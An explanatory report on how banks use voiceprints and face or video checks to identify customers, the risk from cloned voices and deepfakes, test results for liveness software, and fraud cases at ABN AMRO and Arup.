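Wells Fargo invites customers to make their voice their password and to repeat a phrase for "immediate access" to their accounts (*What is Voice Verification?*, online in November 2026). In July 2024, however, it told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that a voiceprint alone would not open an account and that it always paired voice with other methods. Both can be true if the bank checks other things without asking the caller to do anything. Eva Velasquez, who heads the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit in California, gave KQED two examples of such checks, the caller's location and whether the bank recognizes the device. Protection against a cloned voice depends on these checks, which customers can't see.

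Charles Schwab, the broker, introduced its voice service in 2014 and still had the original announcement online in May 2026. Callers say "At Schwab, my voice is my password", on the automated line or to a member of staff, and no longer need a PIN, though they may still need one for "higher-risk transactions" (Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service*). Charles Schwab's *Four quick tips to better protect your account(s)*, online in January 2026, recommends turning on voice ID or setting up a verbal password, which staff must ask for before they discuss the account. In 2026 Schwab also warned clients that scammers can recreate a person's voice from a few seconds of audio, often taken from social media videos or voicemails. A customer worried about cloning would do better with the verbal password, because a caller with a perfect clone of the customer's voice would still fail that check without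 the password.

Fidelity recognises customers' voices during natural conversation and applies the result to all their accounts, including workplace pensions and annuities. It mentions no further proof for large withdrawals, though it may well ask for some. Fidelity says a voiceprint "cannot be duplicated or used elsewhere", which is probably true of the stored numbers, but a fraudster can clone a customer's voice without them. Fidelity also updates each voiceprint as the customer calls. This helps as voices age, but a clone that passed once might shift the voiceprint towards the cloned voice, unless Fidelity has guarded against this.

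Vanguard lists voice verification among its security tools, along with passkeys and physical security keys. It requires security codes as a second factor and may ask callers for one, but doesn't say whether callers whose voices match can skip the code. It promises to repay unauthorised withdrawals from most kinds of account if the customer has met certain conditions, such as never sharing a password. This promise gives Vanguard a good reason to keep false voice matches rare.

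### Australian agencies

The Australian Taxation Office is the clearest example of a public agency that still relies on voice. A tax file number works more like a username than a secret, so a voice match is nearly enough on its own to replace the security questions. According to the office's *Privacy notice* (2026), callers who decline a voiceprint must answer security questions on every call. The office normally creates voiceprints with consent, but sometimes creates them without it to deal with suspected unauthorised access to tax records. After a caller asks for deletion, it may keep an anonymised copy for fraud investigations for up to 18 months. The voice check also works in the office's app, according to the Australian Government Architecture's catalogue entry *Australian Taxation Office voice authentication solution*, which recommends the system as a way to rely less on passwords,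 PINs and security questions.

Guardian Australia's test showed that the welfare agency Centrelink accepted voiceprints in March 2023, but whether it still does is uncertain.

| Organisation | Date of evidence | Is a voice enough by itself? | What a match gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyds Bank, Bank of Scotland | November 2026 | Yes, after account details | Access to accounts by phone |
| HSBC | July 2026 | Yes, after an account or card number | Access to telephone banking |
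| Santander | August 2025 | No, the call must come from the registered phone | Account management by phone |
| Ulster Bank (business) | July 2026 | Replaces the password | Access to telephone banking |
| AIB | August 2026 | Usually, though some questions may remain | Replaces security questions |
| Chase | June 2026 | For some requests | Fewer security questions |
| Wells Fargo | November 2026 | No, by the bank's 2024 statement | Access to certain accounts |
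| Charles Schwab | May 2026 | Yes, but a PIN may be needed for risky transactions | Access to the account by phone |
| Fidelity | July 2026 | Apparently | Verification on all accounts |
| Vanguard | August 2026 | Unclear | Access to accounts by phone |
| Australian Taxation Office | January 2026 | Yes, after a tax file number | Replaces security questions |

None of the voice clones that journalists played to banks moved any money. Lloyds and HSBC tell customers that voice opens telephone banking but don't explain what a caller must do to make a new payment, so "yes" in the table means only that a voice gets the caller in, not necessarily that the caller can then move money.

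### The suppliers that left

The withdrawals so far have come mainly from the companies that sold the software. Microsoft retired the speaker-recognition feature of its Azure cloud service on 30 September 2025 but kept its other speech products, including the one that generates speech. The retired feature could check a speaker's identity from a fixed phrase or free conversation, and Microsoft suggested using it in call centres. Microsoft also cautioned developers that the feature could not tell a live person from an imitation or a recording, so a bank that used it would have had to find a fake-speech detector elsewhere.

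Google removed references to Speaker ID, its voice biometrics service, from its website in July 2025, according to Mitchell's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (2025). Amazon gave its customers more notice: it stopped accepting new customers for Connect Voice ID on 20 May 2025 and ended the service on 20 May 2026.

Voice ID was a more complete product than Microsoft's. It built a voiceprint from 30 seconds of a customer's speech and by default needed ten seconds to verify a later call. It could also compare callers with a list of known fraudsters and score how likely it was that the voice came from a recording or a synthesiser. But according to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, the spoofing score was available only when the organisation had switched on fraud detection. A company that had enabled only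 authentication would have been comparing voices without any test for clones.

Nuance Gatekeeper matters more than any of these because, according to Mitchell, Nuance still had 80–90% of the market when Microsoft bought it in 2022. Matt Smallman, the founder of SymNex Consulting, told Mitchell in August 2025 that Gatekeeper had not been "officially" on sale since July 2024, but that organisations were still buying and using it and Microsoft had set no end date. However, Resemble AI, a rival supplier, says in *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper* that Microsoft announced support would end in December 2025 for the cloud version and in June 2026 for customers running it on their own machines.

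Microsoft's own material doesn't fully support either account. In October 2024, three months after the supposed end of sales, Microsoft's *Introduction to Nuance Gatekeeper integration (preview)* still described a preview feature for connecting Gatekeeper to the company's customer-service software. The product's technical documentation, hosted by Nuance, was still online in July 2026 with a section for release notes. Companies sometimes leave manuals up after discontinuing a product, so this is only modest evidence that the cloud service survived. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing two products. ValidSoft, another competitor, distinguishes Nuance's older software, which ran on customers' own machines, from its cloud successor, Gatekeeper, and writes that Microsoft had already marked some important product lines for retirement.

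Gatekeeper was probably still running at some organisations in mid-2026 with little investment behind it, and the older software was probably being phased out. Resemble AI's dates could still be right, but their only source is a company that wants Gatekeeper's customers. Microsoft published a notice when it closed the Azure feature, and no similar notice for Gatekeeper has turned up.

### What the exits mean

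Three large technology companies retreated from voiceprints within about a year, and consultants attribute this more to the companies than to the technology. Smallman describes voice checks as a niche market and a poor fit for companies that sell standard products at scale, because a bank's system needs a lot of customization. Simon Marchand, another consultant, says in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* that Amazon "didn't know what it was doing with voice biometrics".

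Cloning is part of Smallman's explanation. He says that as synthetic speech became harder to detect, the damage a successful attack could do to a supplier's reputation grew, which made a marginal product easier to drop. He also says that Amazon and Google lacked the fraud watchlists and synthetic-speech detection that the biggest banks need. Amazon's Voice ID had both, but perhaps they were not good enough, since Kassis and Hengartner's attack often got past Amazon's software.

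Amazon's next step is better evidence of its view than anything the consultants say. It recommended that customers move to Pindrop, an Atlanta company that sells voice authentication along with fraud and deepfake detection, and offered a way to transfer the voiceprints they had already collected. Amazon would probably not have helped customers keep using voice checks if it had concluded they were unsafe, though handing customers to a partner was also the easiest way to leave quietly. The exits seem to reflect weak commercial interest, with voice cloning raising the cost of staying in the market.

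New customers are better evidence of demand for voiceprints than Pindrop's revenue, which passed $100 million in 2025 but includes deepfake detection and fraud prevention. In June 2025 Metro Credit Union, a Massachusetts lender owned by its nearly 200,000 members, chose a voice system from Illuma, a small supplier, which said members could reach their accounts "with just their voice". Truity, another American credit union, was telling members in February 2026 to "skip the verification questions and codewords", and may enrol callers automatically. Idaho's P1FCU, by contrast, described voice in May 2025 as an additional layer, and sends a one-time passcode before creating the voiceprint.

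Small lenders like these have fewer wealthy customers for criminals to target, but they also have smaller teams to detect fraud. They are adopting voice checks about a decade after the big British banks did, and after the Vice and BBC tests.

### The case for stopping

In 2024 OpenAI urged banks to phase out voice authentication, but it also wrote that any wide release of voice-cloning technology should include voice authentication to verify that the original speaker had knowingly added their voice to the service. The two proposals are fairly compatible, because a mistake in a cloning company's consent check does less harm than a mistake at a bank. The company can ask a new user to read out a sentence and compare the recording with the voice sample they submitted. But the check would still have to withstand somebody using a clone made with a rival's service, and banks' voice checks have the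 same weakness.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the warning on 22 July 2025 to regulators and bankers at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington. Newspapers shortened his words in a way that changed their scope. *AI’s voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes him as saying that accepting a voiceprint to move a lot of money is "a crazy thing to still be doing" and that AI "has fully defeated that". The Decoder's *Sam Altman warns of "significant, impending fraud crisis" due to AI* quotes a broader claim, that AI has beaten "most of the ways that people authenticate currently", except passwords. An ellipsis comes just before that quotation, so he may well have said both.

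The narrow claim, that AI has fully defeated voiceprints, is close to right. "Fully" is too strong, since Cox needed several attempts at Lloyds, but a check that a determined person can beat in an afternoon should not be enough on its own to authorize large transfers. The broad claim, that AI has defeated most ways of proving identity other than passwords, is harder to defend, at least from these remarks, because a cloned voice does not defeat a code-generating device or a phone that signs a login. The exception for passwords also offers little reassurance for phone banking, since criminals have long been able to buy passwords or trick people into revealing them.

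Altman described a bank where "you say a challenge phrase, and they just do it". It is not public whether any of the banks in the table works that way for large payments. Schwab and Chase say they may ask for more verification when a request is riskier, and Santander requires the registered phone. Fidelity, HSBC and Lloyds could settle the question by stating what a caller must do to send money to a new account.

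Justin Kloczko of Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, objects to the way banks present these services as much as to the risk. He told KQED that voice logins were "fast becoming normalized insanity" and that people were made to feel old for questioning them. Customers have little information with which to judge the risk. Lloyds, HSBC, Fidelity, Schwab, Chase and AIB still compare a voice to a fingerprint in their customer material, a comparison that gives customers no idea how easily someone can copy a voice.

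### The case for keeping

ValidSoft, which sells voice checks and so has a stake in the argument, called OpenAI's advice misguided in *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024), published within two weeks of that advice. James Lee, the chief operating officer of the Identity Theft Resource Center, offered a stronger defence when he told KQED in 2024 that criminals already have the details behind knowledge questions, such as Social Security numbers and addresses. Banner Bank, a regional American bank, also compares voice checks with knowledge questions in its *Voice Verification*, online in July 2026, and tells customers that fraudsters "can't duplicate your voice".

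HSBC UK (2021) reported that Voice ID, which then had more than 2.8 million active users, had stopped almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year, and that the rate of attempted fraud had halved. These are the bank's own figures and predate cheap voice cloning, and some of the criminals may have moved to other targets. Still, the sum is too large to dismiss, and most of this fraud was probably attempted by impostors who used their own voices and failed to match the customer's voiceprint.

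This argument has a gap, because the banks that replaced questions with voice kept the questions as a fallback. Suppose that a prepared criminal has a one-in-two chance of passing the voice check with a clone and a one-in-three chance of answering the questions, and that success at one doesn't affect the other. These numbers are invented. With questions alone, the criminal gets in one time in three. If the bank accepts either proof, the chance becomes

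$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{2}{3}\right)=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

and if it demands both, it is 1/2 × 1/3, or one in six. The same voice check doubles the risk from this criminal when the bank offers it as an alternative and halves it when the bank adds it on top. So whether voice beats questions matters less than how the bank combines them.

A bank can close part of the gap by treating a failed match as a warning. When a caller's voice doesn't match the enrolled customer's voiceprint, the agent can ask harder questions or call the customer back. These extra checks inconvenience genuine customers like Mr N, whose reception was poor that day.

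Lee also argued that most people have too little recorded speech online to attract a criminal, and that thieves prefer methods that work on thousands of victims at once. The first argument is weaker now that free software can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. The second still holds, because a thief has to find each victim's voice and account details and may get only a modest balance. It is least reassuring at Schwab, Fidelity and Vanguard, where a single retirement account can hold far more than a typical current account.

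Another defence of voiceprints is that voice cloning does more damage when criminals use it to deceive customers than when they use it to deceive banks. Smallman considers the biggest threat to be a criminal who rings the customer, pretends to work for the bank and talks them into giving up a password or approving a payment. Knowledge questions are far more exposed to this than voiceprints, because a customer can't read out a voiceprint the way they can a password. However, the call also gives the criminal a recording of the customer's voice.

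Convenience is a serious argument for voiceprints. A voice works from an old landline, needs no app and can't be forgotten. When Santander launched its service in 2019, it stressed that callers would no longer have to key in any numbers. In Barclays' wealth-management trial, 93% of customers rated the system at least nine out of ten for speed, ease of use and security (Finextra's *Barclays rolls out voice biometrics for phone banking*), although customers can judge speed and ease of use much better than security.

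Voice checks also exclude some customers. Lloyds and HSBC each need at least three strong recordings to enrol a customer, which some people with speech impairments can't provide, and both banks discourage people who use speech synthesisers from enrolling. If a bank accepted only voice checks, these customers couldn't use telephone banking. To avoid excluding others, a bank that drops voice checks has to replace them with something that people without smartphones can use.

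Most defenders now treat voice as one signal among several. Velasquez compares layers of security to a bundle of twigs, which are easy to snap one at a time and very hard to snap together. The comparison holds as long as the same attack can't defeat all the layers. A criminal who has taken over a customer's phone can call from the right number and may find recordings of the customer's voice on it, so against that criminal, Santander's checks of the phone number and the voice give little more protection than one check alone.

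In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (20 October 2026), Italian banks also responded to the issue of cloned voices by describing their countermeasures. Smallman thinks the most useful improvement would have to come from phone companies, which could confirm to a bank which device a call is really coming from but mostly don't share that information.

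## Remote face and video checks

Knowing which device is at the other end matters as much for faces as for voices. A deepfake that is useless against the face unlock on a customer's phone may work well against a bank that asks for a selfie. People call both checks face recognition, and some also use the term for showing your face to a bank employee on a video call. The three checks differ in what the camera captures, where the comparison happens and which parts of the check a fake can reach.

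### Phone, server and video call

When a customer opens a banking app with face unlock, the phone compares their face with a numerical description of its owner's face, kept in the phone's protected storage. Many phones measure the depth of the face as well as photographing it. The bank never receives the face data and learns only that the phone has recognised someone enrolled on it. An impostor has nowhere to send a fake video and so needs the phone itself. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI security in finance, mentions optical attacks on depth-sensing face recognition, but these must be carried out at the sensor, so a criminal in another country can't use them.

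In a server-side check, the customer sends a selfie or short video, and the bank or its supplier compares it with an identity document or a photo on file. The image or video comes from a device the bank doesn't control.

On a video call, a bank agent compares the customer's face with a document held up to the camera and asks questions. The agent can improvise, for example by asking the customer to stand up. But the agent usually can't tell where the video is coming from, and because it shows both the face and the document, an impostor who controls it can alter both.

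| Check | What the camera captures | Where the comparison happens | What a deepfake can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face unlock | The face, often with its depth | On the customer's phone | Nothing from a distance |
| Selfie or short video | The face, and often a document | On a server | The server, through the camera or around it |
| Video call with an agent | Face, voice and document, live | In the agent's judgement, sometimes with software | The agent, through the camera or around it |

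The security of face unlock depends on how the bank linked the phone to the account. When a customer buys a new phone, the bank has to decide whether to trust it. If it relies on a selfie, an impostor who passes the check can register their own phone and then unlock it with their own face. *When AI Meets Wall Street* names account recovery and remote account opening as places where a liveness check may be the only barrier to identity theft.

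### A server-side check, step by step

ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, introduced selfie sign-up in 2015. Applicants photographed their identity card or passport, took a selfie and paid one cent through the payment service iDEAL, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. Such checks usually have five steps.

1. The customer photographs an identity document. Software looks for signs of forgery, reads the name and number, and cuts out the portrait. Some services also read the chip in the document.
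2. The customer takes a selfie or a few seconds of video.
3. The software runs a liveness check. An active check asks for a movement, such as a turn of the head, while a passive one analyses the picture without asking for anything.
4. The server turns the portrait and the selfie into vectors and scores how similar they are, much as voiceprint software does with speech.
5. The system combines the results and then accepts the applicant, refuses them or passes the case to an employee.

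Banks want these steps to work for nearly everyone, which limits how suspicious they can be. ABN AMRO advises customers who have no smartphone or tablet to borrow one from a trusted relative or friend, and to delete the scan or selfie from it afterwards, so the bank can't treat an unfamiliar phone as a strong sign of fraud.

*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) treats the core of the decision as two functions. Face verification, FV, compares two images, and liveness detection, LD, examines a sequence of images. Suppose an impostor has a document with the victim's portrait *x* and uses a generator *G* to produce a live video *G(x)* of the victim's face. For a frame *v* of that video, the impostor needs

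$$\mathbf{FV}(x,v)=\text{Verified}\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbf{LD}(G(x))=\text{Detected}$$

where "Detected" means that the software has found a live person. A good face swap satisfies both conditions at once, because it has the victim's features and the impostor's movements. So the two tests are not independent hurdles. A bank that expects one impostor in 100 to pass each test can't conclude that only one in 10,000 will pass both.

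### What the American government's tests found

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the steps separately at a laboratory in Maryland in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. It set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. The table shows how many systems kept out enough fakes or impostors to meet the minimum.

| Step | Systems tested | Systems that met the minimum |
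|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake documents | 7 | 2 |
| Matching, against impostors from a similar demographic group | 16 | 7 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 |

Checking documents was the weakest step. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes. Forged documents are also cheap. *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* (2024), from FS-ISAC, the financial industry's group for sharing threat information, lists an underground website that sold fake identification for $15.

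Face matching did much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers took part. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, ten of the 16 systems met every minimum and five met every goal, although three refused more than half of the genuine users. On the median system, impostors from a similar demographic group produced 11 times as many false matches. Shufti's system, one of the best performers, still made 50 false matches in 250,000 such attempts, or one in 5,000. A thief with many stolen documents can pick the owner who looks most like them, and face-swap software removes the need for any resemblance.

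Liveness results varied widely. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the only passive system to meet the minimum, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. An active system from Idemia Public Security accepted 3.3% of attacks, refused 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds. Another active system stopped every attack but refused about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

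Paravision's system was the only one of the 12 passive systems that did not accept too many attacks. Its product chief said the results showed that passive checks are no longer the weaker option, but they show this only for Paravision's system. That system was more secure than Idemia's active system but not more secure than the active system that stopped every attack, although Paravision (2026) says it beat the best active one on security.

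All these liveness results concern presentation attacks, in which the impostor puts something in front of the camera. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, an earlier NIST test of passive software by Ngan, Grother and Hom, also covers only these attacks. A bank can therefore buy the top-ranked system without knowing how well it detects injected video.

### Why injected video gets further

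Liveness software can learn to spot a mask or a screen held up to the camera. A screen is flat and has glare and a grid of pixels, and a mask has edges and doesn't move quite like skin. Injected video is never filmed by the customer's camera, so it lacks these traces, and the software can look only for small mistakes made by the program that generated the face.

A random prompt stops somebody who has only a recording, because the recording can't respond to an instruction chosen a moment ago. With a live face swap, the impostor turns their own head and the software shows the victim's head turning. In *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025), a deepfake made with a widely available tool passed a test for blinks and eye movements. The researchers had written that test themselves, so it was probably easier to beat than a commercial one. But *Not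 All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies had also beaten checks that rely on motion alone at commercial services and in phone apps.

Firc and colleagues then tested whether prompts could also provoke mistakes in the fake. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 in which one of two face-swap programs replaced their face with someone else's. The swapped video was delivered through a virtual camera (software that other programs recognize as a webcam). An existing deepfake detector that had never been trained on either face-swap program scored each session.

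The researchers measured the detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine recording. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and averaged 0.988 over the random gestures. The complete system, which also required every gesture to be finished in time, accepted 2.8% of the attacks (two sessions) and rejected 11.1% of the genuine sessions (four), more than twice the rejection rate DHS allows.

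Turning the head seemed to help detection, though the sample was too small to be sure. Changing expression gave no clear gain. Covering part of the face with a hand made one of the programs harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.840 compared with 0.910 when the person was still, probably because that program has a setting that keeps hands in front of the swapped face. Banks need to retest their prompts as the tools change, because a prompt that worked against older software can make detection worse against newer software.

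Impostors also took about a second longer to satisfy each prompt. A bank could use the delay as an extra warning, but it would have to measure normal response times for its own customers and connections. The study used six volunteers from one broad ethnic group and two programs, so it is better evidence that gestures help detectors than of how well any commercial product would do.

### Checking the camera as well as the picture

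If a bank can't tell from the picture whether a video is genuine, it can check where the video came from. *When AI Meets Wall Street* recommends this shift from testing the user's response to verifying the video's source.

The strongest check against video being fed directly into a bank's app is device attestation. Hardware in the phone, or the company behind its operating system, signs a statement that the phone is real and in its normal state and that the app is the bank's own, unmodified. The app can then open the camera itself. This makes it much harder to feed the app a video using an altered phone or an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. Somebody with an unaltered phone can still point it at a screen playing a fake video, but liveness software has a better chance of catching this kind of attack, called a presentation attack, so the two defences work much better together than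 apart.

However, the statement normally covers the phone's software, not the light entering the lens, and it generally isn't available in a web browser on a laptop. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test the camera through a browser. The website asks the camera to change its frame height and frame rate, sometimes to odd values, and records what it does and how long it takes. A physical camera has to adjust its hardware, while a virtual one changes a setting in software. In one pair of sessions, the real camera took more than 50 times as long as the virtual one to make four of the six changes.

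The researchers work for Verigram, a supplier in Kazakhstan, and trained their models on 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. All three models had an AUC above 0.9. Checking the camera's name alone would have been much less effective, since nearly three-quarters of the attack sessions gave no name that identified the software. An obvious weakness of the method is that a virtual camera could be written to respond slowly. It also doesn't cover video inserted after the camera stage.

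Other methods look for physical evidence that a deepfake lacks. The pixels in a camera's sensor differ slightly in sensitivity and leave a faint pattern in every picture. The deepfake that passed the blink test in *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* failed a test for this pattern. The bank needs an earlier record of the customer's camera, so the test might protect logins but can't help when a stranger opens an account. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) uses readings from the phone's motion sensors while the customer takes the selfie. This needs no earlier record of the camera, and an impostor using an emulator would have to fake plausible movements as well as a face.

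Laboratories have begun to test injection separately. Biometric Update reported that FaceTec, a supplier, announced in December 2025 that its product had stopped all 48 injection attacks, including emulators and virtual cameras, in an assessment by the testing company BixeLab. That is a good result from a small test. If each attack was a single independent attempt, a system that lets through 6% of such attacks on average would still have about a one-in-20 chance of stopping all 48.

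### The ABN AMRO accounts

The best-documented bank case involved much simpler fakes than a live face swap. In 2025 a man opened dozens of accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names by altering images of his own face, according to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). He took some of the identity documents from social media. Others came from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy when asked.

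The fraud came to light because the applicant carelessly combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man in one application. Nothing in the reports suggests that the bank had spotted the altered faces in the earlier applications. Good face-matching software should have refused the mismatched application immediately, so this may be the one case in which the matching step worked.

The man told the court that he knew nothing about the deepfakes and that someone else had taken over his computer and made the images. On 17 June 2026 the Amsterdam court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026) puts the number of accounts at 47, one more than prosecutors had mentioned in March. He must also pay the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN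 Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026).

That sum is less than €300 per account, but it covers only the bank's compensation. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that criminals used the accounts for, among other things, fraud in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank. The people named on the accounts had never really been customers, and had no statements or app alerts to warn them.

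In this case, altered selfies passed a large bank's check dozens of times over several months. The case is weaker evidence about checks that require video, because the reports describe photographs and don't mention anyone being asked to move.

### Whether reliance on faces is growing

Suppliers publish large growth figures for deepfake attacks. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reports that deepfake detections rose 165% in a year, according to Entrust, which sells identity checks. Entrust counts only what its own systems catch, so the figure could rise because of more attacks, more customers or better detection. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, repeats a projection that AI-driven deepfake fraud would grow 495% in 2026, but it doesn't name a source, so it's best to ignore that number.

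Surveys of banks measure concern better than losses. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that a third of 125 executives surveyed in spring 2025 had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes. In a separate survey of 73 institutions, 77% called deepfakes a moderate or high threat to account applications.

Few of the bankers quoted there wanted to give up biometrics. Stearns Bank said it was combining them with other factors and with warning signs such as a change of device, and Bankwell said it was "actively evaluating" them. The article also says customers may have to take selfies or complete video liveness tests when opening an account or logging in. This is consistent with banks adding face checks as they lose confidence in voices, but it doesn't show how many have done so.

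Mexico offers firmer evidence, because its regulator now requires face checks. On 1 July 2026 the National Banking and Securities Commission added facial biometrics to the fingerprint checks that banks already did for in-person transactions, according to the FIDO Alliance. It gave banks 90 days to introduce liveness checks and required a match of at least 90% with government identity records. The rule applies in branches, where the bank owns the camera and staff can see the customer, so injected video is a much smaller problem than in a remote check. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret because each supplier's software has its own scoring scale, and a threshold of 90 may let in far more impostors on one product than on another.

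The American government's rules no longer accept voice comparison but still allow face checks that meet accuracy and liveness requirements. The evidence suggests that reliance on face checks is rising, though nobody has published a figure for how fast. Face checks have an advantage over voice checks because a phone can provide evidence about its camera that an ordinary telephone line can't provide about a microphone. But a bank that replaces a voice check with a selfie uploaded through a browser gets little of that advantage.

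### Deepfake detectors in video meetings

Ordinary video meetings have no identity document, no stored reference and often no prompt. Partly for this reason, FS-ISAC lists impersonation in online biometric checks and fraud in meetings as separate threats. In a meeting, the fake only has to convince the other people on the call, whether they are interviewing a job applicant or taking instructions from a manager.

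*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) proposes that meeting software include an optional mode that scans for deepfakes during important calls. It warns that no detector is foolproof and recommends using several methods together. It also suggests asking participants to turn their heads or blink at random moments. This would stop a recording, but it would stop a live face swap only if a detector checks for errors as the face moves.

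*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political images and videos that had circulated on social media. The best academic or government detector reached an AUC of 73.67% on video, so given one genuine clip and one fake, it would rate the genuine one as more suspicious about one time in four. Paid detectors generally did better, but all of them struggled, and simple changes to a video could mislead them. Adjusting the score threshold for labelling something fake improved accuracy, but the researchers judged that ordinary users lack the expertise to do it.

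These figures don't apply directly to meetings. The test used only 173 videos, which social media sites had compressed, and most were short and low-resolution. Meeting software can analyze a participant's video for an hour and can examine the camera as well as the picture. But people in meetings mostly sit still and talk, and the detector that Firc and colleagues tested was worse at telling fakes from genuine recordings when the volunteers held still than across all the gestures combined.

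False alarms add up quickly in a group. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine participants, independently of one another. In a meeting of ten genuine people, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 0.096$$

or nearly one meeting in ten. Employees would soon learn to dismiss the warnings, and asking the flagged person whether they are real would be awkward as well as useless.

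A missed fake can also do more harm with a detector than without one, because a company that tells its staff to watch for a warning also teaches them to be less careful when none appears. Lin and colleagues worry that such detectors give false assurance. If a detector had missed the fake colleagues on the Arup call, the employee would have had one more reason to send the money.

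## Payments approved on a familiar voice or face

The employee deceived on the Arup call was already authorized to send the money, so the fake colleagues did not have to get past any software. In frauds like this one, the bank correctly identifies an employee who has mistaken an impostor for the boss.

### How a company approves a payment

Most company payments start with a document, such as a supplier's invoice. A clerk matches the invoice to an order and enters the payment in the bank's software, and a manager approves it. The clerk and manager each log in with something like a password and a code from a device. The bank has good evidence of who approved the payment, but it can't tell whether the stated reason for it is true.

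A company that is buying a competitor or settling a lawsuit may need to make a large payment at short notice, without an invoice and with only a few people informed. The finance team then relies mostly on a senior person's instruction. If the instruction comes by email, a careful employee may want to see or hear the sender first. Recognising the voice or face serves as informal proof of identity, and the payment then goes through the usual software with genuine logins.

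Criminals were exploiting payments like these long before voice cloning. In business email compromise, an impostor writes as a boss, a supplier or a lawyer and asks for a transfer. Reddick, a journalist at The Record, cites an FBI total of $43 billion for June 2016 to December 2021, including attempted transfers. Companies responded by teaching staff to distrust such emails and to speak to the sender before paying, a check that criminals try to get past with cloned voices and faces.

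Accountants interviewed in the Journal of Accountancy's *How CPAs can combat the rising threat of deepfake fraud* advise companies to specify who may initiate a transfer and who may approve it, and to consider accepting requests only through secure channels. These rules have to apply to the chief executive too, because impostors often pose as the person who can grant exceptions.

### The Arup transfers

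In January 2024, an employee in Arup's Hong Kong finance department received a message in the name of the group's chief financial officer, who was based in Britain, inviting him to a video meeting about a confidential transaction. He suspected phishing because the message mentioned "secret transactions", according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Biometric Update's *Deepfake videos looked so real that an employee agreed to send them*. He joined the meeting anyway, and his doubts faded when he saw and heard what seemed to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

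Within a week he had made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reported that he discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office in Britain. Arup confirmed to Prakash that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, and said they had not compromised any of its internal systems.

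In February 2024 Baron Chan, a senior Hong Kong police officer, told reporters that the fake videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the employee, according to Hong Kong Free Press. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator that June, gives the same account. The police believed that the impostors had built the meeting from public video clips and the executive's recorded voice. The impostors made an excuse to end the meeting and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

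The police inferred that the fraudsters used recordings. Chan said he believed the fraudster had downloaded videos in advance and added AI-generated voices, according to Tech Monitor. The employee's account is consistent with this, since the "chief financial officer" spent most of the meeting giving instructions and then left in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*. But police said the fraudsters had also held one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff, where a recording is hard to pass off as a person because nobody else is there to talk. Those calls may have been very short, or some of them may have been live.

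If the police are right, the fraud was technically simple, because the fake never had to answer a question or turn its head on request. Asking for either would probably have exposed it. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the police cybercrime bureau, told reporters that staff rarely ask because people don't like to interrupt a superior and the impostor pretends to be too busy to stay. Baron Chan said the number of senior people on the screen added to the pressure.

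Before acting on a suspicious message, the employee looked for confirmation in a meeting that the sender had arranged. The call to head office, which reached people the fraudsters didn't control, came only after the fifteenth transfer. If the transfers were of equal size, the same call after the first one would have limited the loss to about HK$13 million. The police were still investigating in June 2024, and the government's answer to the legislator mentions no recovered money.

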